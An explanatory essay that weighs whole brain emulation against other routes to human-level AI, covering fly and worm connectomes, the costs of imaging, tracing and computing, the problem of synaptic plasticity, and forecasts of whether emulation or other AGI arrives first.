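Eon's fly had no nerve cord, which largely organises a real fly's leg and wing movements. The male connectome includes one. A preprint and the data came out in October 2025, and the final paper appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls the connectome the first map of a fly's brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton had published its own combined map in June and also called it a first.

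Comparing male and female fly brains suggests how precise a copy might need to be. The neurons for the senses and muscles are mostly the same in both sexes. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male's brain are missing from the female's or clearly different there, and 12% have different wiring. These fairly small differences help explain why males court and females lay eggs. The differences between two people's brains may matter just as much to an uploader and be much harder to find.

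Within days of the paper's publication, programmers were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo describes a project by Alex Wormuth in which each frame of Doom stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, the network's activity controls the game, and damage to the player activates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Other people connected the network to Minecraft or trained it to make the poses from the song "Y.M.C.A."

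Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, enjoyed these projects but found that most of those with available code do not complete the loop from sensing to movement. He gives three reasons:

- Some barely use their senses. The creator of a demonstration of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, said that it had been overtrained on one track and could not play others. It had mostly learned a fixed sequence of moves.
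- Some put a very flexible trained program on top of the connectome, and that program can learn the game almost regardless of the wiring beneath it.
- Some use backpropagation to adjust the connectome itself. The network then has the fly's layout, but its connection strengths come from the game.

Mineault says getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem, and that nobody has uploaded a fly. The nerve cord should help, because a simulation can now follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons without a hand-made shortcut. But the connectome does not include how much force each motor neuron produces in its muscle, so someone still has to work that out.

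### Forty years with a worm's connectome

Progress with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, suggests that a better map may not be enough. The geneticist Gerald Rubin, a senior scientist on the male fly project, was a student at the laboratory that mapped the worm's neurons. According to Rubin, quoted in IBTimes Australia, his colleagues bought a giant computer in the early 1970s, took about two years to find out that it was too weak, and then traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers.

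They published the wiring in 1986. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes two of the main attempts to simulate the worm from it. OpenWorm, a project of the 2010s, combined the connectome with models of the worm's ion channels and the mechanics of its body. BAAIWorm, a newer model from China, added a closed loop in which the simulated worm moves and senses the results. Schons considers both remarkable given their small budgets, but says they still reproduce only a limited range of behaviour, often inaccurately.

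By his account, a modern laptop can comfortably run a model of an insect's brain, so computing power isn't the obstacle. The worm is hard to simulate because its connectome leaves out much of what its neurons do. Most of them send smoothly varying signals rather than spikes, so a simple threshold doesn't describe them. They also influence one another through chemicals that spread beyond the synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings from living worms in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread.

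Flies may be unusually well suited to this kind of modelling. Mineault points out that their brains are very similar from one animal to the next and that wiring determines much of a fly's behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A method that simulates a fly's feeding reflex well could therefore do much worse on a person's memories.

### What a wiring map leaves out

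The neuroscientist Jakob Macke told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows the routes information could take through the brain, but not which one the brain uses. To find that route, a modeller needs several kinds of data that the connectome lacks.

| Missing from the map | What Shiu's model does instead | Does it matter for AI built from scratch? |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly and quickly each synapse acts | Multiplies the synapse count by one constant and uses one delay | No, because training sets the weights |
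| Each cell's shape, ion channels and resting activity | Makes all neurons identical and silent at rest | No, because simple units already work well |
| Direct electrical connections between neurons, which the images do not reveal | Leaves them out | No |
| Neuropeptides, hormones and other signals that depend on hunger, arousal and so on | Leaves them out, and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation | Only as a source of ideas |
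| Plasticity | Keeps every connection fixed | Yes, for machines that must keep learning |

Macke, Turaga and their colleagues found a way to fill some of these gaps in the fly's visual system. They took a network's wiring from the connectome, kept it fixed, and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The Transmitter reports that the trained network accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to which images. The method needs a clear task to train on. It's easy to say what a motion detector should do, but much harder to say what a fly's whole brain should do, let alone a particular person's.

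This is one of several places where emulation borrows from AI. Neural networks traced the neurons, found the synapses and guessed the neurotransmitters. So far, AI has borrowed much less from emulation. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male connectome, suggests in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly's architecture could inspire more efficient artificial systems. It might, since the fly does a lot with few neurons and little energy. But an engineer could borrow that architecture by starting from the published map and training the weights, without measuring any real synapses.

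Plasticity is again the problem that both projects share. To solve it, researchers would have to watch synapses change in living animals, because even a better connectome would come from one dead animal at one moment. A connectome can show which synapses exist, but not the rule that strengthened them. An AI engineer would need only one rule that works well in a machine, while someone emulating a brain would need the rules for every kind of synapse in it, along with the current strength of each synapse.

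## What emulating a human brain would take, and how much of it AI also needs

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap describes how someone might emulate one. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it up and image it with many automated microscopes at once. Software would turn the images into a model, and experiments on living neurons would supply what the images lacked. Researchers would then correct the model and repeat the experiments until the model matched the results.

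That is still roughly the plan. Zanichelli and colleagues divide it into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running the model. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. According to Premise 4, copying the brain's mechanisms takes the same knowledge and tools as brain emulation. The simplest way to test that is to check whether an AI company also needs each thing an emulation needs.

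### Eth's map of the technologies

In 2017, Eth mapped in broad terms what three routes to artificial minds would need. On his map, AI built from scratch needs computing hardware and AI research. Brain-like AI needs hardware and neuroscience. Emulation needs hardware, neuroscience and nanoscale neural probes, which are sensors that would record chemical and electrical activity inside the synapses of a living brain. Nobody has built such probes. Hardware is the only thing all three routes need directly, although AI research helps brain-like AI and emulation indirectly by improving chip design and the analysis of brain data.

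Two of the routes use neuroscience, but brain-like AI mostly needs its concepts, while emulation needs its details. In the case of dopamine, an engineer who wants a machine to learn from rewards can use the idea of a prediction error, which takes one line of algebra. Someone emulating a brain has to know which cells release dopamine, how far it spreads, which receptors it meets and how quickly it disappears. To upload a person, they also need to know how all of this is arranged in that person's brain.

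Eth doubted that the 2008 plan could supply those details. Slices of dead tissue show structure but no activity, and neurons in a dish may behave differently from neurons in a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues have since weakened part of this objection with a method that made more than 20 kinds of protein visible in the same piece of mouse brain, so a scan can record some of a synapse's chemistry as well as its shape. But the scan still captures only a single moment, so Eth's objection about activity still applies.

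### Imaging the brain

A typical human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, fine enough to trace the thinnest branches of neurons, it would take 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels to image. At two bytes each, the raw images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15% of the 16 zettabytes that one forecast gave for the world's total storage in 2025. Researchers have compressed such images by a factor of 128 without spoiling the later tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, an amount the largest technology companies could probably store.

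Taking the pictures is harder. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and, allowing for downtime, image at most about 200 million voxels per second:

1.2 × 10²¹ voxels ÷ 200 million per second = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

Finishing in ten years would therefore take 19,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a published estimate of about 30,000, and say an advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. At those prices, 30,000 microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion.

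Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which moves the synapses far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain this way in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 890,000 years to image a human brain. Another design captures voxels 56 times faster, but its images are not sharp enough to trace every neuron. If someone combined the first design's sharpness with the second's speed, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. At the faster design's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, before chemicals and staff. Each extra round of protein labelling would add to the time.

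The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, a little less than a millionth of the whole.

Scanning also destroys the brain, so if the technicians discover afterwards that they should have labelled another protein, they can't label it and scan again. An AI developer who leaves something out of a training run can repeat the run, at worst losing a lot of money.

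AI built from scratch needs none of this equipment. Engineers building brain-like AI might want to see how a typical patch of cortex is wired, but they can use existing samples. One covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and includes recordings of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons.

### Tracing the neurons

Images are no use for emulation until someone has worked out which voxels belong to which neuron. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth. If the software loses track of the axon once in every 10,000 images, it makes five mistakes per millimetre on average and has less than a 1% chance of tracing the whole millimetre without a mistake.

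People correct these mistakes by hand. In the human sample, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000 neurons. For a whole brain:

86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 150 million person-years.

AI is quickly reducing the work of checking. PATHFINDER, which Januszewski and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint, first generates many ways of joining fragments into whole neurons. A second network then uses a larger region to assess which of the resulting shapes are plausible. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the system reportedly lets people check 84 times as much tissue when the images are high quality. Even if it did equally well on a human brain, about 1.8 million person-years of checking would remain. The system would have to improve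 much further, though AI has been improving fast on problems like tracing.

Another approach is to give each neuron its own chemical label, so that software can match two pieces of the same cell even when the images between them are damaged. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has labelled neurons in mouse tissue with combinations of 18 proteins, which made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. In a human brain, about 330,000 neurons would share each combination, so the software would also have to use their positions. Getting the labels into nearly every cell is also an unsolved problem.

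The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), an overview of the field, shows it heading towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion.

No AI company has to trace a neuron in order to build a chatbot.

### Finding out what each neuron does

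*State of Brain Emulation 2025* says the main barrier to better models is experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. The shortage is worst for recordings of living brains. Nobody has recorded nearly all the neurons in any animal at once. The best attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons in the cortex at once, but only twice a second, far too slow to catch single spikes.

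In people, one of the best probes can record about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. Microscopes can't record all the others, because light scatters in brain tissue and gives a clear view only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

They therefore propose mapping and recording the same small animals, learning how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, and then applying the results to a human map. This plan is sensible, but nobody knows whether rules learned from flies or fish would work for a human cortex, and it would be hard to check.

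Switching neurons on and off is more informative than watching them. A fly's brain has 140,000 neurons and so about 20 billion ordered pairs, which is too many to test, but only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, as Pospisil and colleagues assume, only those 2 million pairs need testing. Testing only connected pairs helps much less with a person. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so even if each connected pair shared ten of them, there would be 17 trillion pairs to measure. The method also requires neurons genetically modified to respond to light, so it can't be used in people for now.

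Nobody knows how much detail an emulation must have. The simplest spiking model takes between 4 and 40 operations to simulate a neuron for a millisecond, while a model that tracks ion channels takes hundreds or more than a thousand. Someone building brain-like AI can start with the simple model and, if the machine learns well, has no reason to study the ion channels. Learning well isn't enough to show that an emulation can leave them out.

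### Learning and memory

Synapses change in different ways over seconds, hours and weeks, and some appear or vanish. Zanichelli and colleagues' highest rating for plasticity requires a model to include all this growth and pruning. They consider tracking such changes reliably to be largely beyond the field's abilities. Microscopes that can image living synapses capture only a few at a time, mostly near the brain's surface.

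Small errors in a learning rule can accumulate. Suppose a real synapse gets 1.1% stronger each time a certain event occurs, while the model's synapse gets 1% stronger. After 100 events the real synapse is 10% stronger than the model's, and after 1,000 it is 2.7 times as strong. Real synapses have limits that would stop such growth, but the model has to reproduce those limits accurately too.

The effects of some drugs suggest how sensitive memory is to chemistry. A person who has taken a benzodiazepine can often hold a conversation but remember little of it the next day. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might seem fine in a short interview but become a different person over time.

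Experiments on cultured neurons could supply some of the missing rules. A technician would grow a neuron, stimulate it, fix it chemically and measure what had changed. If each measurement cost $100, a million of them would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows whether an emulation would need closer to a million measurements or a hundred million.

Plasticity is the strongest case for premise 4, because AI developers also want machines that keep learning. But they can sell a language model with fixed weights, while an upload that could never form new memories would fail at much of its purpose.

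### Computing, memory and data links

On the website for their report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier roadmap gave 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10²² FLOP/s for a much more detailed electrical model.

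A rough calculation shows where most of the work comes from. Suppose the simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, with eight operations per update:

170 trillion synapses × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The neurons themselves add only 2 or 3%. The total is 14,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match what a brain can do.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second. It is much faster at multiplying large matrices, but emulating a brain would make poor use of that speed because the brain's connections are scattered.

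1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 67 trillion ≈ 209,000 chips

At 700 watts each, they would draw 146 megawatts, about 7 million times the brain's 20 watts, and cooling would add to this.

That estimate is too low for this way of running the simulation because it leaves out the time needed to read memory. With 16 bytes per synapse, the chips would have to read 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. Each H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes per second, so the simulation would need 9 million of them.

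An emulation can avoid this by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, as neuromorphic chips do. If neurons average one spike per second and each arriving spike takes 100 operations, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons still need constant updating and now account for most of the arithmetic. The limit becomes storage for the synapses, which takes about 3 petabytes, or perhaps 5 if each synapse must also record its recent activity for learning.

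| What the chips must do | H100s needed, updating every synapse constantly | H100s needed, updating on spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | About 5,000 |
| Reading memory | 9 million | A few thousand, and more in practice |
| Holding 3 to 5 petabytes, at 80 gigabytes per chip | 37,500 to 62,500 | 37,500 to 62,500 |

So the less demanding method needs about 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which would draw 26 to 44 megawatts, still 1.3 to 2.2 million times as much power as a brain. A system of 40,000 chips would hold 3.2 petabytes, just enough for the smaller estimate. With 10,000 chips, it would hold only 0.8 petabytes, so engineers would have to shrink the data to between a quarter and a sixth of its size by storing less precise numbers or deleting weak synapses. Nobody has shown that an emulation would still work after this. It seems especially risky for an upload, because some of a person's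 memories may depend on weak synapses.

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the larger fleet would cost $75,000 to $125,000 for each hour of the emulated person's life, enough to hire many human experts instead.

AI companies already run data centres of this size, so computing power isn't what prevents a human emulation. Lu and colleagues have simulated a network with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Each processor had 16 gigabytes of memory, which works out to less than five bytes per synapse. But the researchers took the wiring from brain scans that show only thick bundles of fibres and filled in the individual connections statistically, so the network doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain.

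Chips simulating one brain also have to exchange spikes constantly. At 10,000 steps per second, they have a tenth of a millisecond to finish each step, including the time for messages to arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks in computing. Developers of large language models face the same two bottlenecks and spend enormous sums on them. Better memory and links between chips are the clearest need that all three routes share, and people working on emulation can buy what the AI industry has paid to develop.

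### A body for the brain

A brain without a body gets no signals from eyes, skin or gut and has nothing to move. An emulation therefore needs a simulated body, or at least a program that sends it plausible signals and interprets its commands. It also needs a substitute for hormones. The best simulated bodies so far are those of small animals such as flies.

A human body would be far more complicated, although an upload might manage with a crude one. People live with paralysis, blindness or deafness and remain themselves. It is much less clear how a brain would react to losing nearly all its usual signals at once.

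Chatbots don't need a body. Robot developers use simulated bodies because a robot can fall repeatedly in software without being damaged, and brain modellers have borrowed some of the same physics programs. But a robot's simulated body only has to match the robot, so it doesn't need a spinal cord or a bloodstream.

### Checking the result

An AI developer can test a model by giving it problems and marking the answers. A brain emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal processes correctly, and two expensive projects showed how hard that is to verify.

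The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland began in 2005, before any large maps of mammal brains existed. One of its latest models has 4.2 million neurons from a rat's cortex and 14.2 billion synapses. The project's software placed synapses where the branches of simulated neurons came close together, then removed enough to match the densities seen in real tissue. The model's activity resembled recordings from rats in several respects. Critics such as the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produced a possible brain with realistic statistics instead of a measured one. Zanichelli and colleagues add that very different settings can produce similar activity, so a match with some recordings doesn't show that the model works the way the rat's brain does.

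Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain, also launched the European Union's Human Brain Project in 2013 to simulate a human brain. Many neuroscientists protested that this was premature, and the project changed its leadership and its goals. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced useful brain atlases and software, but no simulated human brain. Some of the money helped to fund the SpiNNaker chips, which are used to build brain-like computers.

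Lu and colleagues' human-sized network shows why matching fMRI scans is a weak test. The network's activity matched a person's scans with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, and above 0.98 in the regions where the researchers fed in signals, even though its individual connections are mostly invented. fMRI averages over so many neurons that a great many different networks could pass the same test.

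A better test would be to stimulate or silence particular neurons and check whether the model and the animal respond alike. Researchers can do this in flies but mostly not in people, so an uploader would have to rely heavily on behaviour. Friends could test the upload's memory fairly well by asking about things only the original person knew, but they would have more trouble telling whether its character would still be the same in five years.

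None of this is necessary for AI built from scratch, where success means doing the task. The same goes for brain-like AI, unless its developers want to prove that it is brain-like.

### Which way the help flows

AI helps with emulation in ways besides tracing neurons. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, which could reduce the number of staining rounds needed. Modellers use backpropagation to fit their simulations to recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues used language models to draft parts of their report.

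Work on brain emulation has helped AI much less than AI has helped it. Many of the techniques that made large networks trainable came from mathematics and engineering, and none of these required a connectome, let alone an emulation. Examples are residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and the Adam method, which chooses how far to adjust each weight.

The AI industry's spending also suggests that mapping brains is not the quickest way to better AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, a tiny amount compared with what AI companies spend on chips. These companies could easily afford to map brains on a far larger scale, and probably would if they expected it to improve AI fastest. This is only moderate evidence, since companies under pressure to release a product every few months may neglect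 research that takes ten years.

Eth worries that technology that brings emulation closer will often bring brain-like AI closer too, and that brain-like AI may arrive first because its builders don't need to understand the brain completely. If he is right, people trying to emulate a brain would solve many of the problems of brain-like AI along the way. But premise 4 requires the reverse, that people building brain-like AI must solve the problems of emulation, and nothing in his map supports that.

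### The case for learning from brain models

Some researchers expect brain models to do much more for AI than this record suggests. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says such models could help "reverse-engineer evolution's solutions to hard computational problems". Zanichelli and colleagues mention people who hope for AI with an architecture like the brain's, which might make it easier to give machines human values.

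The first hope has a good argument behind it. With a working emulation, a scientist could record every neuron at once, delete one synapse, and replay the same second with nothing else changed, which is impossible in a living brain. If people learn from so little data because of some mechanism that nobody has guessed, experiments like these might be the fastest way to find it. The past record would then be a poor guide, because nobody has had such a tool before.

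The most valuable discovery AI developers could get from a brain emulation would probably be about how the brain learns, which existing models represent worst. Researchers can't find out how synapses should change from a model whose synapses are fixed. They would have to work out much of this in the laboratory before they could learn anything about it from an emulation, and by then AI developers could read the answer in the published experiments.

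An insect's brain could be enough for the discovery, since flies and bees can learn. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars. If a bee's brain yielded a better learning algorithm, engineers could use it at once, but people hoping to upload a mind would still have nearly all of the scanning, tracing and checking ahead of them.

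| What a human emulation needs | Where it stands | Does AI built from scratch need it? | Does brain-like AI need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the whole brain, fine enough to show synapses | About a millionth of a human brain | No | No, small samples are enough |
| Every neuron traced | Complete for worms and flies | No | No |
| The behaviour of each type of neuron | Incomplete even in worms | No | Only the general principles |
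| The rules by which synapses change | Poorly known | It needs some way to keep learning, from any source | Yes, but one good rule may be enough |
| About 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or far less with updates on spikes | Available in large data centres | Yes, though the amount depends on the design | Yes, probably less |
| 3 to 5 petabytes of fast memory, with fast links between chips | Available, but expensive | Yes, in smaller amounts | Yes, in smaller amounts |
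| A simulated body | Good for flies, crude for people | Only for robots | Only for robots |
| Proof that the model works like the original inside | No accepted standard | No | No |
| For uploading, one person's own wiring and synapse strengths | Nobody has tried | No | No |

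## Forecasts of which kind of artificial mind comes first

According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, most researchers expect another kind of human-level AI to arrive before anyone emulates a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known dissenter.

### Dates for a human emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, wrote a program that makes up a possible future, records when emulation arrives in it, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run works like this:

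1. The program picks how much detail an emulation needs, usually somewhere around the electrical behaviour of neurons, and works out the computing power required.
2. It picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for the falling cost of computing. Together these give the year when a project can afford the hardware.
3. It picks a year within the next 30 when large-scale scanning research begins. It then adds about ten years for the scanner and a much less certain period for the neuroscience.
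4. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

Among the runs that reached emulation, 2.4% did so before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. But in 20% of all runs, computers never became powerful enough, so the overall chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40% (0.8 × 50%). Sandberg's earlier version used different data on computing costs and gave a median of 2059. In that version, 51% of runs never reached emulation, so the chance of ever reaching it was 49%.

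Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that Sandberg's model makes computing costs approach a permanent minimum by about 2040. Sandberg later added a version without the minimum. He also warned that the results mostly reflect his own guesses.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs of Sandberg's model, a share that looks too high in 2026. At roughly $25,000 each, the 40,000 chips needed to hold one of the simpler emulations would cost $1 billion, the top of his range. Experimental data is now scarcer than hardware, so the date of the first emulation depends largely on neuroscience, which Sandberg considered the hardest part to estimate.

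Schons gives earlier dates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He found brain emulation absurd in 2023, when a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse's brain could take 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for human proofreading. He now thinks the mapping would take about five years and $100 million, because microscopy, protein labels and tracing software have improved. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or young fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s.

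He considers those dates optimistic, and the later ones assume that the work on small animals goes well. His error bars add ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, so the human date could be as late as the late 2090s. MIT's McGovern Institute reports a slower estimate for the mouse, with the wiring map alone taking another 10 to 15 years.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much. Technicians still have to cut, stain and image tissue, and chemical reactions limit how fast many of those steps can go.

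### Dates for human-level AI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2047. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is underestimating progress.

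The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts in early 2026 because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. The evidence it trusts most is a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR later corrected its figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the increase is still at least fourfold.

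At the other extreme, Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Bouchard argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, that current models cannot do this, and that making them larger will not change that.

These forecasts also change a lot over time. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says that expected dates moved much closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but by the end of the year were later than where they had started. Survey wording matters too, and a commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* mentions a case in which rewording a question changed the answer by a factor of 750,000. A median forecast of 2050 is better evidence of disagreement among experts than of anything happening that year.

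### Hanson's case for emulations first

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy run by emulated people, or "ems". He assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.

He based this on AI researchers' estimates of past progress. He had asked them how far their subfields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, the range he gives in *Researcher returns diminish*. He expected emulations sooner, within roughly a century.

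Hanson also argues that ordinary AI should develop slowly because intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). If so, programmers have to build the tools one by one, while a working emulation would get the brain's whole collection at once.

Hanson's estimate of the rate of progress has not held up. It implies that a typical subfield should have covered 2.5 to 5% of the distance since 2016, but programs that write prose or computer code have clearly covered far more. Household robots are closer to his prediction. Hanson dismissed the AI demonstrations of the time because earlier ones had seemed just as impressive without leading to a sudden leap. That argument was reasonable in 2016, but it is hard to apply to systems that millions of people use at work.

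According to AISafety.info, as of 2024 he still expected emulations to arrive before other forms of *cheap* human-level AI. It is unclear whether he has changed his mind since. The word "cheap" makes his position harder to defend. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running an early emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. To compete with a worker paid $40 an hour, it would have to become 500 to 2,000 times cheaper. If the cost halved every two and a half years, that would take another 22 to 27 years.

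### Would brain-like AI arrive on the way?

Nick Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author on the 2008 roadmap, argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that work on emulation might produce brain-like AI first. Eth reports that Bostrom therefore thought it might be better to promote AI built from scratch, even if emulation were the safest kind, because brain-like AI would be the most dangerous. The spillover argument runs roughly as follows:

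1. Researchers will model the brain part by part, testing each model against living tissue.
2. Some of these tests will reveal what a part does or how it learns.
3. AI developers can use such a discovery immediately and fill the gaps with ordinary code.
4. Emulators have to wait until every part works.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* places the danger zone anywhere between 5 and 95% of the problems solved. AISafety.info compares people working on emulation to someone in 1900 who had a mostly working mechanical bird and could have turned it into a fixed-wing aeroplane.

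Hanson argues that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares a brain to an old computer program. A programmer can study what the program does and write a new version, or write an emulator that makes a new computer behave like the old one. The emulator can run the old program even if nobody knows how the program works. Emulating a brain, Hanson says, would take cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals.

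He also doubts that a finished emulation would teach AI developers much. Reading another programmer's tangled code is a poor way to learn programming, and he expects brains to be at least as tangled. He thinks the ability to inspect emulations would speed up the development of other AI by less than a factor of two.

In 64% of Sandberg's runs, the neuroscience needed for emulation was finished before the hardware or the scanner, which would have given AI developers time to use it, possibly decades. In another 35%, neuroscience came last, and Sandberg notes that a breakthrough could then produce emulations suddenly, leaving little time to build something else from the same discovery. But even in the 64%, the finished neuroscience might be accurate cell models that explain very little about thinking, as Hanson expects.

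The spillover argument looks stronger than Hanson's reply, mainly because AI developers could copy a good learning rule from the brain without copying the rest of it. But the argument compares emulation only with brain-like AI. If AI built from scratch reaches human level in the 2030s, it will arrive before both.

### Eliasmith's timeline after eleven years

In 2015 Eliasmith, who built the brain model Spaun, predicted that within fifty years artificial agents would move, adapt and think about as well as an average person. The deadline is 2065, so it is too early to judge the prediction, but his account of how it would happen can already be checked.

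He expected the number of neurons that a machine could simulate in real time to grow about tenfold every five years. It has grown faster than that, from a million on TrueNorth in 2014 to 1.15 billion on Hala Point in 2024, but nearly all of the increase came from using more chips.

Eliasmith also thought that ordinary computers would need too much power, so neuromorphic hardware would become the usual choice for artificial agents. So far, AI companies have paid for the power instead. He had high hopes for the Human Brain Project, which ended without simulating a human brain. He thought critics who said that huge amounts of data would not be enough were "probably correct". Language models trained on huge amounts of data can do much more than that suggests, though the critics may still be right about lifelong learning and physical skill.

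His date could easily be too late. The route he proposed, through spiking neurons and brain-like hardware, has contributed very little to the leading systems of 2026.

### The answer changes with the definition

Schons said in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", since they reproduce some of what brains do. But in his essay he says their different architecture means they are not brain simulators.

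The forecasts likewise describe different achievements. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was predicting a machine that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a test that a perfect emulation of an ordinary person would fail.

| What counts as the first artificial mind | Most likely to get there first |
|---|---|
| Matches an average adult at short written tasks | Language models, arguably already |
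| Outperforms nearly all professionals in every desk job | AI built from scratch |
| Learns a new skill from as little experience as a person needs | Uncertain, and the best opening for brain-like AI |
| Moves and adapts like a person, in a body | AI built from scratch, perhaps with a borrowed learning method |
| Does most jobs more cheaply than people | AI built from scratch |
| Is conscious | Depends on which theory of consciousness is right |

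If consciousness requires the brain's own organisation, an emulation could be the first artificial mind in Searle's sense, even if machines had taken over every office job fifty years earlier. None of the forecasts above covers this possibility. Searle himself would deny that an emulation was a mind in this sense.

"Emulation" is an equally loose term. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that experts' dates generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Mind uploading, which requires copying a particular person's brain, would come later still.

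### Why two medians are not enough

Suppose the median date is 2050 for human-level AI and 2064 for emulation. The probability that emulation comes first depends on this 14-year gap, on how uncertain each date is, and on whether the two dates are correlated.

If both forecasts are bell curves, the uncertainty in the gap is

s = √(a² + e² − 2rae)

where a and e are the standard deviations of the AI and emulation dates, and r is the correlation between them. Emulation comes first whenever the gap turns out to be negative.

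| Standard deviation of each date | Correlation | Chance that emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 2% |
| 20 years | 0.8 | 13% |
| 20 years | 0 | 31% |

Sandberg's quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 20 years for emulation. The medians are the same in every row, but the chance that emulation comes first varies by a factor of 15. Both forecasts also assume that the technology arrives. Counting the runs in which emulation never arrives lowers its chance of being first, while counting the panel's 20% chance of no AGI by 2100 raises it.

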